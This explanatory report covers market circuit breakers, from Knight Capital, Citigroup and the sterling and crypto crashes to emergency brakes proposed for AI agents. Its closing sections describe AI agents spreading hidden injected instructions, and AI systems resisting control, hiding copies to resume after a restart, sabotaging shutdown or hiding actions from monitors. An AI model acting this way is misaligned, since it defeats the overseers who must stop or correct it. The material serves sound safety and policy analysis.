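The software was handling 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

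Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

Knight even had a suitable limit, a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unwanted shares collected. But the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, so a person had to notice a breach and act on it. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

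The market's circuit breakers were little help. Under the rules at the time, single-stock pauses did not apply until 9:45, 15 minutes after the trouble began. With large purchases in some stocks and sales in others, an index was unlikely to fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

### Limits that act before the order leaves

The Market Access Rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that could have prevented most of this. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker's systems must block it if it would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or resemblance to earlier orders suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, so customers can't switch them off. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

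European rules add a requirement that closely fits Knight's failure. A firm must count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. This control can stop a program before anyone works out why it is repeating itself.

The kill switch that European rules also require is less precise. It leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken, and it can add to the risk if it stops a program that has bought shares but not yet sold futures against them. For Knight, a kill switch in the first minute would still have been far better than none. But someone has to decide to use it, and Knight had no adequate procedure to guide staff in an incident like this.

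### What Citigroup's controls let through

Citigroup had automatic checks in place on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, described what happened next in notices published in May 2024.

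| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| What Citigroup's controls blocked | $255 billion |
| What went on to a selling program | $189 billion |
| What the program sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped 57% of the order, but no check blocked the basket as a whole, so the program still received an order more than 3,000 times too large. The trader had also seen a pop-up containing 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. Staff who monitored trades in real time were too slow to pass on the alerts they received.

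Share prices fell sharply across Europe for a few minutes. Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

After the partial block, the program's slow pace did the most to limit the damage. It was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it had completed less than 1% of the order when the trader cancelled. Its designers presumably chose that pace to get better prices, not for safety, but it gave a person time to notice the mistake. Knight's software had no such pacing and had done most of its damage before anyone understood what was happening. Even so, the program's $1.4 billion of sales shook the market, so a slow pace protects others only if the market can absorb sales at that pace.

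### Charging for messages

Some exchanges restrain programs by the number of messages they send. A common measure is the order-to-trade ratio:

order-to-trade ratio = (orders entered, changed and cancelled ÷ trades) − 1

A person who places one order that trades has a ratio of zero, while a market maker whose program sends 101 messages for each trade has a ratio of 100. The exchange can charge for messages above a chosen ratio or forbid them.

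Such charges can hurt liquidity, because market makers need to keep changing their quotes. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) found that liquidity worsened on the Italian stock exchange after it introduced a fee for traders with high order-to-trade ratios in 2012. Canada's regulator introduced a fee based on messages the same year. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that the most active programs cut back and spreads widened.

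Norway's exchange avoided this. *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) found that the exchange's 2012 fee left liquidity largely unchanged. The fee ignored orders that stayed in the book for more than a second, so market makers could avoid it by leaving their quotes up a little longer. The contrast suggests that what an exchange counts toward a fee matters more than whether it charges one, though three countries with different markets are too few to be sure.

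Neither the ratio nor the fee would have done much to stop Knight's program. Millions of its orders were resulting in trades, which keeps the ratio low, and a fee charged at the end of the month would not have stopped the program at 9:31 in the morning. A limit on orders per second, which British trading venues must impose, takes effect immediately. But the limit has to be high enough to allow ordinary market making, so a slower program could still do harm without reaching it.

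### What counts as a machine?

All of these rules need a way to recognise the trading they restrict. South Korea's sidecar identifies programs mainly by the number of stocks they trade. Korea Exchange's *Program trading* defines program trading as all index arbitrage, plus any trade in which one person deals in more than 15 KOSPI stocks at once. For the KOSDAQ, Korea Exchange sets the number at ten or more.

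This definition made sense when computers were mostly used to trade whole baskets of shares. Today it misses a high-frequency program that trades one stock thousands of times a minute but catches a pension fund's routine sale of 20 stocks. Traders also have an obvious way to avoid it, which is to sell fewer stocks at a time. The NYSE had trouble keeping its definition current. In April 2007 it proposed an update, as the title of the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Amend NYSE Rule 80A.40(b)* records, and six months later it dropped the collar. It kept the definition for record-keeping, where mislabeling a trade does less harm.

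European law instead classifies trading as algorithmic if a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. This is closer to what people mean by a machine, but an exchange can't tell from an order whether a computer set its details, so it must rely on firms to label their orders honestly. For high-frequency trading, the law adds a test that an exchange can carry out, which is whether a firm averages at least two messages a second in one security, or four a second across all securities on a venue. A firm can stay just below these rates, but it has to slow its trading to do so.

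The two accidents show that some orders don't fit neatly into "human" or "machine". Ordinary customers placed the 212 orders at Knight, and software multiplied them. At Citigroup, a person made the mistake and a program carried it out. A rule that exempted orders begun by people might have exempted both. The limits that would have helped most are a ceiling on the firm's total position and a rejection of any absurdly large order. Both apply to all orders, regardless of who or what sent them.

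## What happens when one market stops and linked markets keep going?

A halt applies only to the market where it is called, but people can usually trade the same thing, or something closely linked to it, elsewhere. They may move to a venue that is still open, or traders on that venue may withdraw because they have lost the price they relied on. In European shares, trading on other venues has mostly died down until the main exchange reopened, with little sign of harm. But a pause in currency futures may have deepened the pound's crash in October 2016, and when cryptocurrencies crashed in October 2025, exchanges failed one by one, with no shared mechanism to slow or stop trading.

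### Moving or withdrawing

Suppose a share trades on a main exchange and on a smaller one with a tenth as many waiting orders. The price falls from $50 to $46, and the main exchange halts trading for five minutes. A fund that still wants to sell 10,000 shares can send them to the smaller exchange, where they will push the price down much further than they would have on the main exchange. Orders moved this way when the NYSE slowed trading in individual stocks in May 2010.

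But market makers on the smaller exchange normally set their bids by the main exchange's price. Without that price, they can't tell whether the share is worth $46 or $44. If they keep bidding $46, they will mostly buy from people who know it is worth less. So they bid much lower or cancel their bids, and the fund may find no buyers.

*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory by the economists Cespa and Foucault in which a loss of trading in one market spreads to a linked market and back. For example, currency dealers and futures dealers learn from each other's prices. When futures trading thins out, the futures price becomes less informative, so currency dealers want a bigger discount before they buy. Currency trading then thins out too, which makes the currency's price less informative for futures dealers.

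Whether traders move to another venue or stop trading may depend on whether they notice that the main market's price is missing. According to *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013), most US traders in 2010 watched only a combined feed of prices from all venues, so they didn't see that some venues had frozen. By contrast, when a main European exchange failed to open in the morning, prices on the alternative venues hardly moved.

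### Separate halts in Europe

European exchanges set and trigger their own halts, so researchers can observe what happens on the venues that stay open. *Coordination of circuit breakers?*, by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, examined 2,337 interruptions on Deutsche Börse, the main German exchange. During the interruptions, trading on the other venues fell significantly and Deutsche Börse's share of trading rose sharply. The researchers found no evidence that volatility spread to the other venues. The usual theory predicts instead that trading will move to those venues and take the volatility with it.

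Guillaumie and colleagues studied European trading halts in 2016 for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. They describe a "hidden" circuit breaker on smaller venues. When the main exchange halts, traders on these venues act much as if the halt applied to them, even though no rule stops them from trading.

The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* found a similar pattern in London. It covers 51 halts between January 2014 and June 2015 in shares of the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized companies. Trading largely dried up on other venues while the London Stock Exchange held its five-minute auction. It became effectively impossible in dark pools, which are private venues that match orders at a price taken from elsewhere. The FCA found that this was because the London Stock Exchange's price no longer fed into the one they used.

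So a halt on a dominant exchange can cover a whole market without a common rule. But these are halts in single shares, when dealers can still get some idea of a share's worth from the rest of the market and most sellers can wait five minutes. A drop in volume also doesn't show that the few people who did trade got a fair price.

There is some evidence that other companies' shares suffer when one stock is paused. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced in 2010, documents spillovers from paused stocks to related ones that were still trading. The study tested whether arbitrageurs who trade on the relationship between two stocks spread the disturbance. However, a stock paused only after an extreme price move, and that move alone could unsettle related stocks.

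MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, lets each exchange choose its own thresholds for halting trading but requires it to take account of how liquid each instrument is. An exchange that is important for an instrument's liquidity must be able to notify its national regulator of a halt, so that regulators can decide whether to stop trading elsewhere. A five-minute halt leaves them little time to decide, so most of the coordination between markets during a short halt probably comes from traders' own caution.

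### The pound loses 9% in the night

In the spot market, traders exchange currencies at today's price, often privately with a dealer. CME's currency futures market is small by comparison, but anyone can see its prices.

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar and recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published its investigation as *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). The timeline below combines extracts from that report, as quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, with the account in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). Both accounts use data from a Thomson Reuters platform that normally handles 5% to 10% of spot trading between the pound and the dollar.

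| London time | On the Thomson Reuters platform |
|---|---|
| 00:06 to 00:07 | About £60 million of orders wait near the current price |
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Traders exchange about £252 million, nearly all of it urgent selling, and the pound falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:14 | Spreads, little changed until now, begin to widen |
| 00:07:17 | Almost no orders to buy pounds remain |
| About 30 seconds later | Buyers return for a short time |
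| Shortly after 00:09 | Buy orders disappear again |
| 00:09:30 | The order book starts to refill |

CME's automatic safeguards paused sterling futures during the crash. The current version, described by the futures industry body FIA (2025), pauses trading for five seconds if a price moves too far within a millisecond or within a second. For crude oil, the limits are 50 cents in a millisecond and $1.50 in a second. These pauses can occur any number of times.

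The BIS found no single cause. Holders of options had to sell pounds as the price fell, and stop-loss orders probably added to the selling. These sales appear to have contributed both to the stop in futures and to the shortage of orders on the main spot platform. The BIS says these disruptions "encouraged further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data from those venues".

The best evidence for this explanation is that there wasn't enough selling to account for the whole fall. Noss and his co-authors estimated from past trading that the observed sell orders should have moved the price by 1.03% to 2.87%. The pound's 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds fits this range, but the full fall was at least three times as large as the highest estimate. The underlying study, *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017), says the difference might support the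 idea that the futures pause amplified the fall. The later account adds that it is difficult to know how much weight to give the pause.

Dealers certainly withdrew. Schroeder and colleagues studied privately traded sterling derivatives, nearly all of them forwards (agreements to exchange currencies at a later date). During the 21 minutes they counted as the crash, dealers traded less than 1% of their normal volume, and buying and then selling back cost about 60 times as much as usual. Dealers normally pass on the risk of client trades by trading with one another, but these trades fell from 61% of all transactions to 2%, so dealers could hedge only 31% of their client trades.

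The same study found that poor liquidity in the derivatives market reduced liquidity in the spot market, and vice versa, as Cespa and Foucault's theory predicts. But the derivatives were not CME's futures, so this is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for blaming the pause. Dealers also had other reasons to withdraw. Many of the staff on duty at that hour had little experience of trading sterling and were allowed to take less risk than their colleagues in London. The futures pause probably made matters worse, but it may have been a minor factor.

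Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in the BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) that no major institution had suffered material losses from the sterling flash event and that very little of the disturbance spread to other markets.

### Small markets that set the price

An accident on 28 November 2025 gives clearer evidence that currency dealers depend on futures. According to FX Markets' *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*, a cooling fault in a data centre stopped CME's markets from 2:40 a.m. London time. Currency futures account for only about 2% of the volume in spot trading and simple forwards. Yet *CME outage sparks FX soul search* reports that spreads in currencies with active futures widened to two to four times their normal size, and to as much as 124 times at some non-bank trading firms. At least one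 such firm withdrew all its currency prices.

No currency crash caused this stoppage, so a crash can't explain the wider spreads. But we can't attribute them to the loss of futures prices alone, because the currency platform EBS, which CME owns, also went down, and the outage fell on the day after Thanksgiving, when US trading is usually thin. Still, if losing a market with 2% of the volume can disrupt the rest this much, a market's volume is a poor guide to how safely an exchange can halt it alone.

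Price limits on stock futures can have a similar effect. In March 2020, S&P 500 futures sometimes reached their overnight limit, which blocked any trade at a lower price, while the SPY fund kept trading. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* reports that the prices of the futures and the fund differed by more than 2% and that overall volume in these linked products fell by nearly 90%. Some of that drop came directly from blocking trades in the futures. Optiver, a trading firm that needs both markets open to manage its risk, wants exchanges to coordinate overnight as they already do during the day.

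### Crypto without a common brake

At 4:50 p.m. New York time on Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff. Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and they bore the full impact of the news. *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* (White, 2025) reports that Bitcoin fell at least 10% within minutes and that the typical cryptocurrency fell 54%, according to the trading firm Wintermute.

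Borrowing made the fall much worse. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, and some exchanges let them bet up to 100 times their own money. Suppose a trader bets $100 on a coin rising, with $10 as collateral. If the coin falls about 9%, the exchange automatically sells the position before the $10 runs out. The sale pushes the price down a little more, which can force the exchange to sell other people's positions too.

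In a crash, the exchange may find no buyer for A's position until the price reaches $85. A has then lost $15 but put up only $10. An insurance fund normally covers the missing $5. If the fund is empty, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which means closing B's winning bet at $90, so that B makes $10 instead of $15. This balances the exchange's books without another sale in the market, but B may have made the bet to protect coins held on a different exchange. If so, B now has a reason to sell those coins, which would push down the price on that exchange too.

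The crash wiped out more than $19 billion of leveraged positions. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes it as the largest use of auto-deleveraging so far, with several exchanges resorting to it at once. On Hyperliquid alone, *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counted about $2.05 billion of positions closed this way, concentrated in the five minutes from 5:16 p.m. White argues that auto-deleveraging probably saved some exchanges from collapse, but that it also removed orders from already thin order books.

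Meanwhile, Binance's website went down for a time, and customers of Coinbase, Kraken and Robinhood reported that they couldn't trade. Exchanges sold some customers' positions while those customers couldn't add collateral. Users of Lighter, a newer exchange, lost roughly $50 million in its outages, according to The Defiant's *Lighter distributes points to users affected by platform outage*.

The outages also hampered the arbitrageurs who normally keep prices consistent across exchanges. USDe, a coin designed to be worth one dollar, fell to $0.65 on Binance for about 90 minutes but kept its value on Curve, a decentralised exchange, according to Armani (2025), in *Dune Digest 032*. Traders who had used USDe as collateral on Binance could therefore lose their positions because of a wrong price. Binance paid about $283 million to users affected by this and two similar cases, according to The Block's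 *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Binance maintains that the crash came before the coins involved lost their value. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, has also denied that Binance was a key driver of the forced sales, as Bloomberg Law's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports.

### Would halts have helped?

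White thinks the crash was so severe partly because there were no circuit breakers to give buyers time to return. CME already halts trading in its cryptocurrency futures for two minutes after a 10% move within an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. More than 90% of cryptocurrencies lost over 10% in the crash, so the same rule would probably have halted trading in almost all of them.

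A two-minute halt would have done little for people who had borrowed too much. White notes that turning ordinary money into crypto for collateral is often slow, and many of the forced sales would have gone ahead once trading resumed. Price bands might have helped more by blocking obviously wrong prices. The Cosmos token briefly fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, which blamed such falls partly on limit orders that traders had left in the book for years. These orders had much the same effect as the stub quotes of 2010.

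An exchange that runs as shared software on many independent computers can stop itself under a rule written in advance, so the common objection that nobody can halt such an open protocol is only partly true. But its operators may be slow to agree on anything new. At dYdX, one of these exchanges, a calculation error at about 5:35 p.m. made a collateral pool look short of money. dYdX's *October 2025* (2025) explains that a built-in failsafe then stopped the entire system, including forced sales. Restarting was harder, because enough of the independent operators had to install a repair first. Trading resumed at 1:41 a.m., about eight hours later, and briefly used outdated prices because some operators hadn't restarted their price feeds.

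The stronger objection is that a halt on only some exchanges would widen the price gaps between them. The outages acted as unplanned partial halts, and White blames them for letting prices diverge so far. An exchange may also lose business if it is the only one to adopt a strict emergency rule. *Autodeleveraging* reports that the value of open positions fell by nearly half on Hyperliquid after the crash but recovered on Binance and Lighter. Many people blamed the drop on Hyperliquid's aggressive use of auto-deleveraging, though traders may have had other reasons to leave.

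### Who could stop every linked market?

Exchanges that want to halt together need a common trigger, a price feed they all accept, and an authority that can make every venue comply.

| Market | Who can impose a brake | Shared price | Common trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | The SEC, through rules that bind every exchange | Yes, from a central processor | Yes |
| EU shares | Each exchange, with regulators able to extend a halt | In practice, the main exchange's price | No |
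| Spot currencies | Each platform or dealer, for its own trades | In practice, partly the futures price | No |
| Cryptocurrencies | Each exchange, or the operators of each protocol | No | No |

Currency trading would be hard to bring under one rule because spot trades lie outside MiFID II, as the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) points out, and dealers in several countries can arrange them privately. FX Markets' *CME calls for circuit breakers across FX platforms* reports that CME has urged more currency platforms to adopt pauses like its own. Wider adoption would reduce the risk of halting only futures, but it wouldn't cover trades that dealers arrange directly with clients.

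Exchanges would also have to agree on the rule before a crash. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) looked for early signs of instability in crypto prices before the October crash. One standard sign, that successive price movements increasingly resemble one another, appeared in only 4 of 39 versions of the test, and volatility jumped most clearly during the crash itself. Exchanges watching only prices would have had no useful warning and no time to negotiate a rule.

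A common halt would have to cover the markets that others take their prices from, and the automatic sales that borrowers can't postpone. If exchanges stopped ordinary trading but kept closing positions at the last available price, borrowers would lose those positions with no chance to find a better price. Europe's experience with single shares shows that the halt would not have to cover every trade.

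## What brakes of this kind have been proposed or tested for AI?

Researchers have tested emergency brakes on AI trading agents, so far only in simulated markets. In one study, an automatic freeze on the agents' orders prevented crashes that a version of the US price bands mostly failed to prevent. Outside finance, several researchers have proposed slowing AI systems in stages, and a bill in the US Congress mentions throttling as an option. In a real emergency in 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its models' work instead of slowing it.

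### AI agents as traders

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account. Trading agents typically rely on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read news and prices and choose what to buy or sell. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

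Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was concerned that agents might respond in the same way to the same event and worsen a fall in prices. She asked whether the whole market needs a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, in case faulty AI models set off a collapse.

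Breeden did not suggest a trigger or say who would operate such a brake. Market-wide halts already stop trading after a large fall in prices, so a new one would presumably have to react to something other than price, or stop only the AI agents.

BIS is working with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, on *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market in which language models will manage investment portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Its stated aims include finding out whether AI agents amplify stress and exploring ways to change their behaviour. The project started on 4 June and has not published any results.

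It is still unclear how similarly such agents behave. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than human participants did. It also describes a simulated market in which similar instructions led to similar trades.

### A freeze that doesn't wait for the model

Wang and Saxena first tested how three language models trade by showing each model 108 market situations, three times each. The model held 300 shares in every situation, and half of the situations included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. Two of the models sold every time they saw the headline, and the third sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

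The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent acted every four minutes, because one widely used trading design takes about that long to reach a decision. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above. With 400 agents, the fake headline made the price fall by at least 5% in every run. The researchers also simulated a large outside seller whose orders caused a fall about as deep as the one in May 2010.

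This table gives the average size of the deepest fall. The agents copy the model that was quickest to sell when prices dropped, a version of DeepSeek.

| | Fake headline | Large outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no brake | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, US price bands | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, limits on each agent's holding and loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
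| 400 agents that ignore news without a second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The automatic freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. In this quiet market, a fall of well under 1% is enough to trigger it. A simple program applies the freeze without calling the language model, which would take four minutes to respond.

The price bands did badly in the headline scenario. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the reference price fell along with the market, and trading did not pause in any of 300 runs. In the outside-seller scenario, trading paused about twice per run, which reduced the damage but did not remove the agents' contribution to it.

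The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss order at the same point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The stop-loss sales set off a cascade, which the freeze could not stop because those orders bypassed it.

A sensitive freeze also triggers when nothing is wrong. In an hour with no shock, it stopped agents based on DeepSeek 0.6 times on average and those based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. Since each freeze lasts ten minutes, the Gemini agents could have lost more than a third of the hour. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms, and the freeze and loss limit together still prevented most of the damage.

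The simulation suggests that a freeze does not trap investors when the bad news is true. When the stock's real value dropped by 8%, agents without brakes pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held the shares. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price ended close to the new value.

These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy test. The simulated agents get no warning that a freeze may be coming, so the magnet effect cannot appear. The bargain hunters follow a fixed rule and never leave the market. Every agent also has the brake, whereas in a real market each broker would have to install it.

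### Slower agents and staggered agents

The same study comes close to testing a throttle, although the researchers varied the agents' speed only to check that their results were robust. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents and no brake. The smaller seller sells a little over half as many shares as the large one, over a period twice as long.

| How often each agent decides | Large outside seller | Smaller outside seller |
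|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 35.9% | 24.2% |
| Every two minutes | 24.6% | 13.6% |
| Every four minutes | 17.3% | 6.6% |
| No AI agents | 9.2% | 2.6% |

Slower agents did less damage because the bargain hunters had time to buy between rounds of selling. Even at the slowest of these speeds, though, the agents almost doubled the larger fall.

Slowing every agent equally did not prevent the crash after the fake headline, which happened in every run at all three speeds. Staggering the agents, by giving each its own interval of between one and ten minutes, helped. With 400 agents, the market then crashed in only 13% of runs. These agents were also slower on average, so the benefit may not come entirely from the staggering. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs.

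### A cap on how much the agents trade

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested a brake that works over days instead of minutes. In his model, AI agents manage the savings of millions of clients, who together own 5% of the stock market. The simulated market has 20 stocks, whose underlying movements come from real US share prices between 1990 and 2022.

The danger in this model comes mainly from rules meant to protect each client. Half of the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile. Three in ten cut a client's shareholdings by half after a loss of 15%. When the market drops, many agents therefore sell at about the same time.

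Kohli's "participation breaker" adds up AI agents' trading and limits it for the day once the total is too high. Suppose 10 million shares normally change hands in a day, and the agents together try to sell 3 million. A breaker that trips at 20% of normal volume and then caps the agents at 10% would let them sell 1 million. The agents would slow down without stopping, and everyone else could trade as usual.

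He measured the five-day fall, caused by the agents alone, that the market would exceed only 1% of the time. With agents managing 5% of the market, that fall was about 1.4% in his main results. The table shows how much each measure reduced it.

| Measure | Reduction | Days on which the breaker was active |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker trips at 30% of volume, cap of 15% | 27% | 10.2% |
| Breaker trips at 20%, cap of 10% | 35% | 14.6% |
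| Breaker trips at 10%, cap of 5% | 59% | 54.4% |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | 24% | No breaker |
| Agents use differing rules for selling | 52% | No breaker |
| Both of the above, plus the 20% breaker | 63% | 0.7% |

The tightest breaker restricted trading on more than half of all days, so it worked more like a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. Varying the agents' selling rules achieved nearly as much without interrupting trading. When the agents' rules varied and trading was slower, the breaker was rarely triggered.

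Spreading clients across more AI companies had almost no effect. Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argues that adding more agents cannot reduce the risk created by a shared AI model. In Kohli's results, much of the danger comes instead from the automatic selling rules, which can be identical even if the AI models differ. More variety among AI companies helped in one case, limiting the damage when a single company's model received false information.

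Kohli also replayed the crash of early 2020 with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. With all three measures from the last row of the table, the extra fall was 2.5 points, but the margin of error was just as large, so the benefit is uncertain.

A participation breaker needs someone to add up trades across competing firms. Kohli proposes that each firm report only an encrypted total, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. The noise did not affect the breaker with 10 million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it set off false alarms on an additional 23% of days.

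Wang and Saxena used real language models, but Kohli's agents follow fixed rules. No other investors in his model anticipate the agents' sales, either to profit from them or to buy at a discount. The comparison between measures is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### Limiting how far a bad instruction spreads

Trouble can also spread from agent to agent through messages. A text can contain hidden instructions, and an agent that obeys them may pass them on. Wang and Saxena describe this with the mathematics that epidemiologists use for outbreaks. If each message reaches k agents, and each of them obeys and forwards it with probability p, one compromised agent leads on average to

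R = k × p

further compromised agents. If R is 1 or less, the outbreak dies out. If R is greater than 1, it may still die out by luck, with a probability q that is the smallest solution of

q = (1 − p + p × q)^k

The chance of a lasting outbreak is 1 − q. The researchers took p from published tests of how often AI models obey such instructions.

| Model and value of p | 5 readers per message | 10 readers | 20 readers |
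|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

The study did not test a brake, but its formula can be used to estimate how strict one would need to be. For the more resistant model, limiting each message to nine agents would lower R to 0.96, so outbreaks would die out. If a model obeyed only 1% of the time, each message could have up to 100 readers before outbreaks could sustain themselves.

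The risk is probably lower than the table suggests, because the published tests measured only whether a model obeyed a message, and for an outbreak to spread, an agent must also forward it. The formula also treats each agent's response as independent and applies only to the early stage of an outbreak. Limiting messages would not stop a crash like the one in the simulated market, where agents influence one another through the price without exchanging messages.

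### Brakes for AI systems in general

Two proposals apply circuit breakers well beyond trading. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider a future in which huge numbers of AI agents buy services from one another. They want these agents to operate inside a controlled market with built-in brakes. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents and increasingly severe measures against an AI system that is actively resisting control.

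| Proposal | Trigger | Action | Who acts | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | A breach of risk limits, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents | Higher fees or rate limits for the fastest agents, up to a pause of all non-essential activity | Automatic systems, with trained people able to intervene | After someone has identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |
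| Gruetzemacher, accidents | Systems interacting too fast or depending on one another too closely | Rate limits and local kill switches, up to national and international shutdowns | Automatic systems within a company, then regulators and governments | Quick, but first into a "safe mode" for checks |
| Gruetzemacher, resisting AI | An AI system working against human control | Isolation, then network and data centre shutdowns, and finally power cuts | Officials of higher rank at each step | Only after verifying that the threat is gone |

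The lower tiers in the proposal from Tomašev and colleagues are forms of throttling. Under another of their measures, which is close to an instance cap, the market would isolate an agent that starts creating new agents too quickly and limit its computing resources.

The proposal also covers the case where an agent has passed parts of its task to others, so stopping that agent may not stop the work. An operator would need a record of every delegated task to interrupt them all. The proposal would also keep the details of the monitoring secret from the agents, to make it harder to game.

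The proposal gives no numerical thresholds and does not define "non-essential" activity, hard decisions that someone would have to make before an emergency. It also depends on agents working inside a controlled market with verified identities, so it would not cover agents that already act on the open internet.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from AI systems that resist control by what happens at the restart. An accident ends when the connection between the systems breaks, so it is fairly safe to reconnect them after a check. An AI system that resists control could wait for the restart and carry on, perhaps from copies hidden on other computers, and a quick reset would then undo the benefit of stopping it.

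But responders would have to know which kind of incident they were facing, and he leaves detection and verification outside his framework. He even describes accidents in which many AI systems together behave much like an adversary, though none of them intends to. If responders mistook resistance for an accident, they would restart too soon. The opposite mistake could keep essential services offline needlessly. The safe mode reduces the first risk if it does limit what the system can do.

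He also wants the brake to fail safe, so that systems disconnect if someone disables it. He generally advises against automatic triggers for the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm could do catastrophic harm. He argues that circuit breakers are politically easy to adopt and could be in place soon, since power grids and stock markets already have them. This is more plausible for a company's own rate limits than for a regulator's power to shut down AI systems across the economy.

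### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In July 2026, US Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; Lieu, 2026), which Congress has not passed. The bill also mentions gentler measures than a kill switch but gives them a weaker legal position.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer the law through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

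Within 90 days, the agency would have to make rules requiring each company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Throttling appears in a separate list of measures that the agency must consider when it writes the rules but need not require. These include slowing inference, restricting access and reducing the computing power allotted to the system. Less computing power would in practice also limit how many copies could run. The bill does not specify how a company would throttle a system, which it might do in software or perhaps through controls built into the chips.

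The power to issue emergency orders has a similar gap. The Secretary could order a company to take action in proportion to the incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order "may include" any of the four required actions, which does not rule out others, so the Secretary could probably order a company to slow a system down. But the company might be unable to comply quickly if the rules had not required it to prepare.

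The graduated measures are for use when there is evidence of a credible risk, whereas an emergency order requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred. Harm that a company did not intend counts as an incident if it involves at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An incident would also include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody was hurt. These broader definitions would allow an order before serious damage, but could also cover fairly minor misbehaviour.

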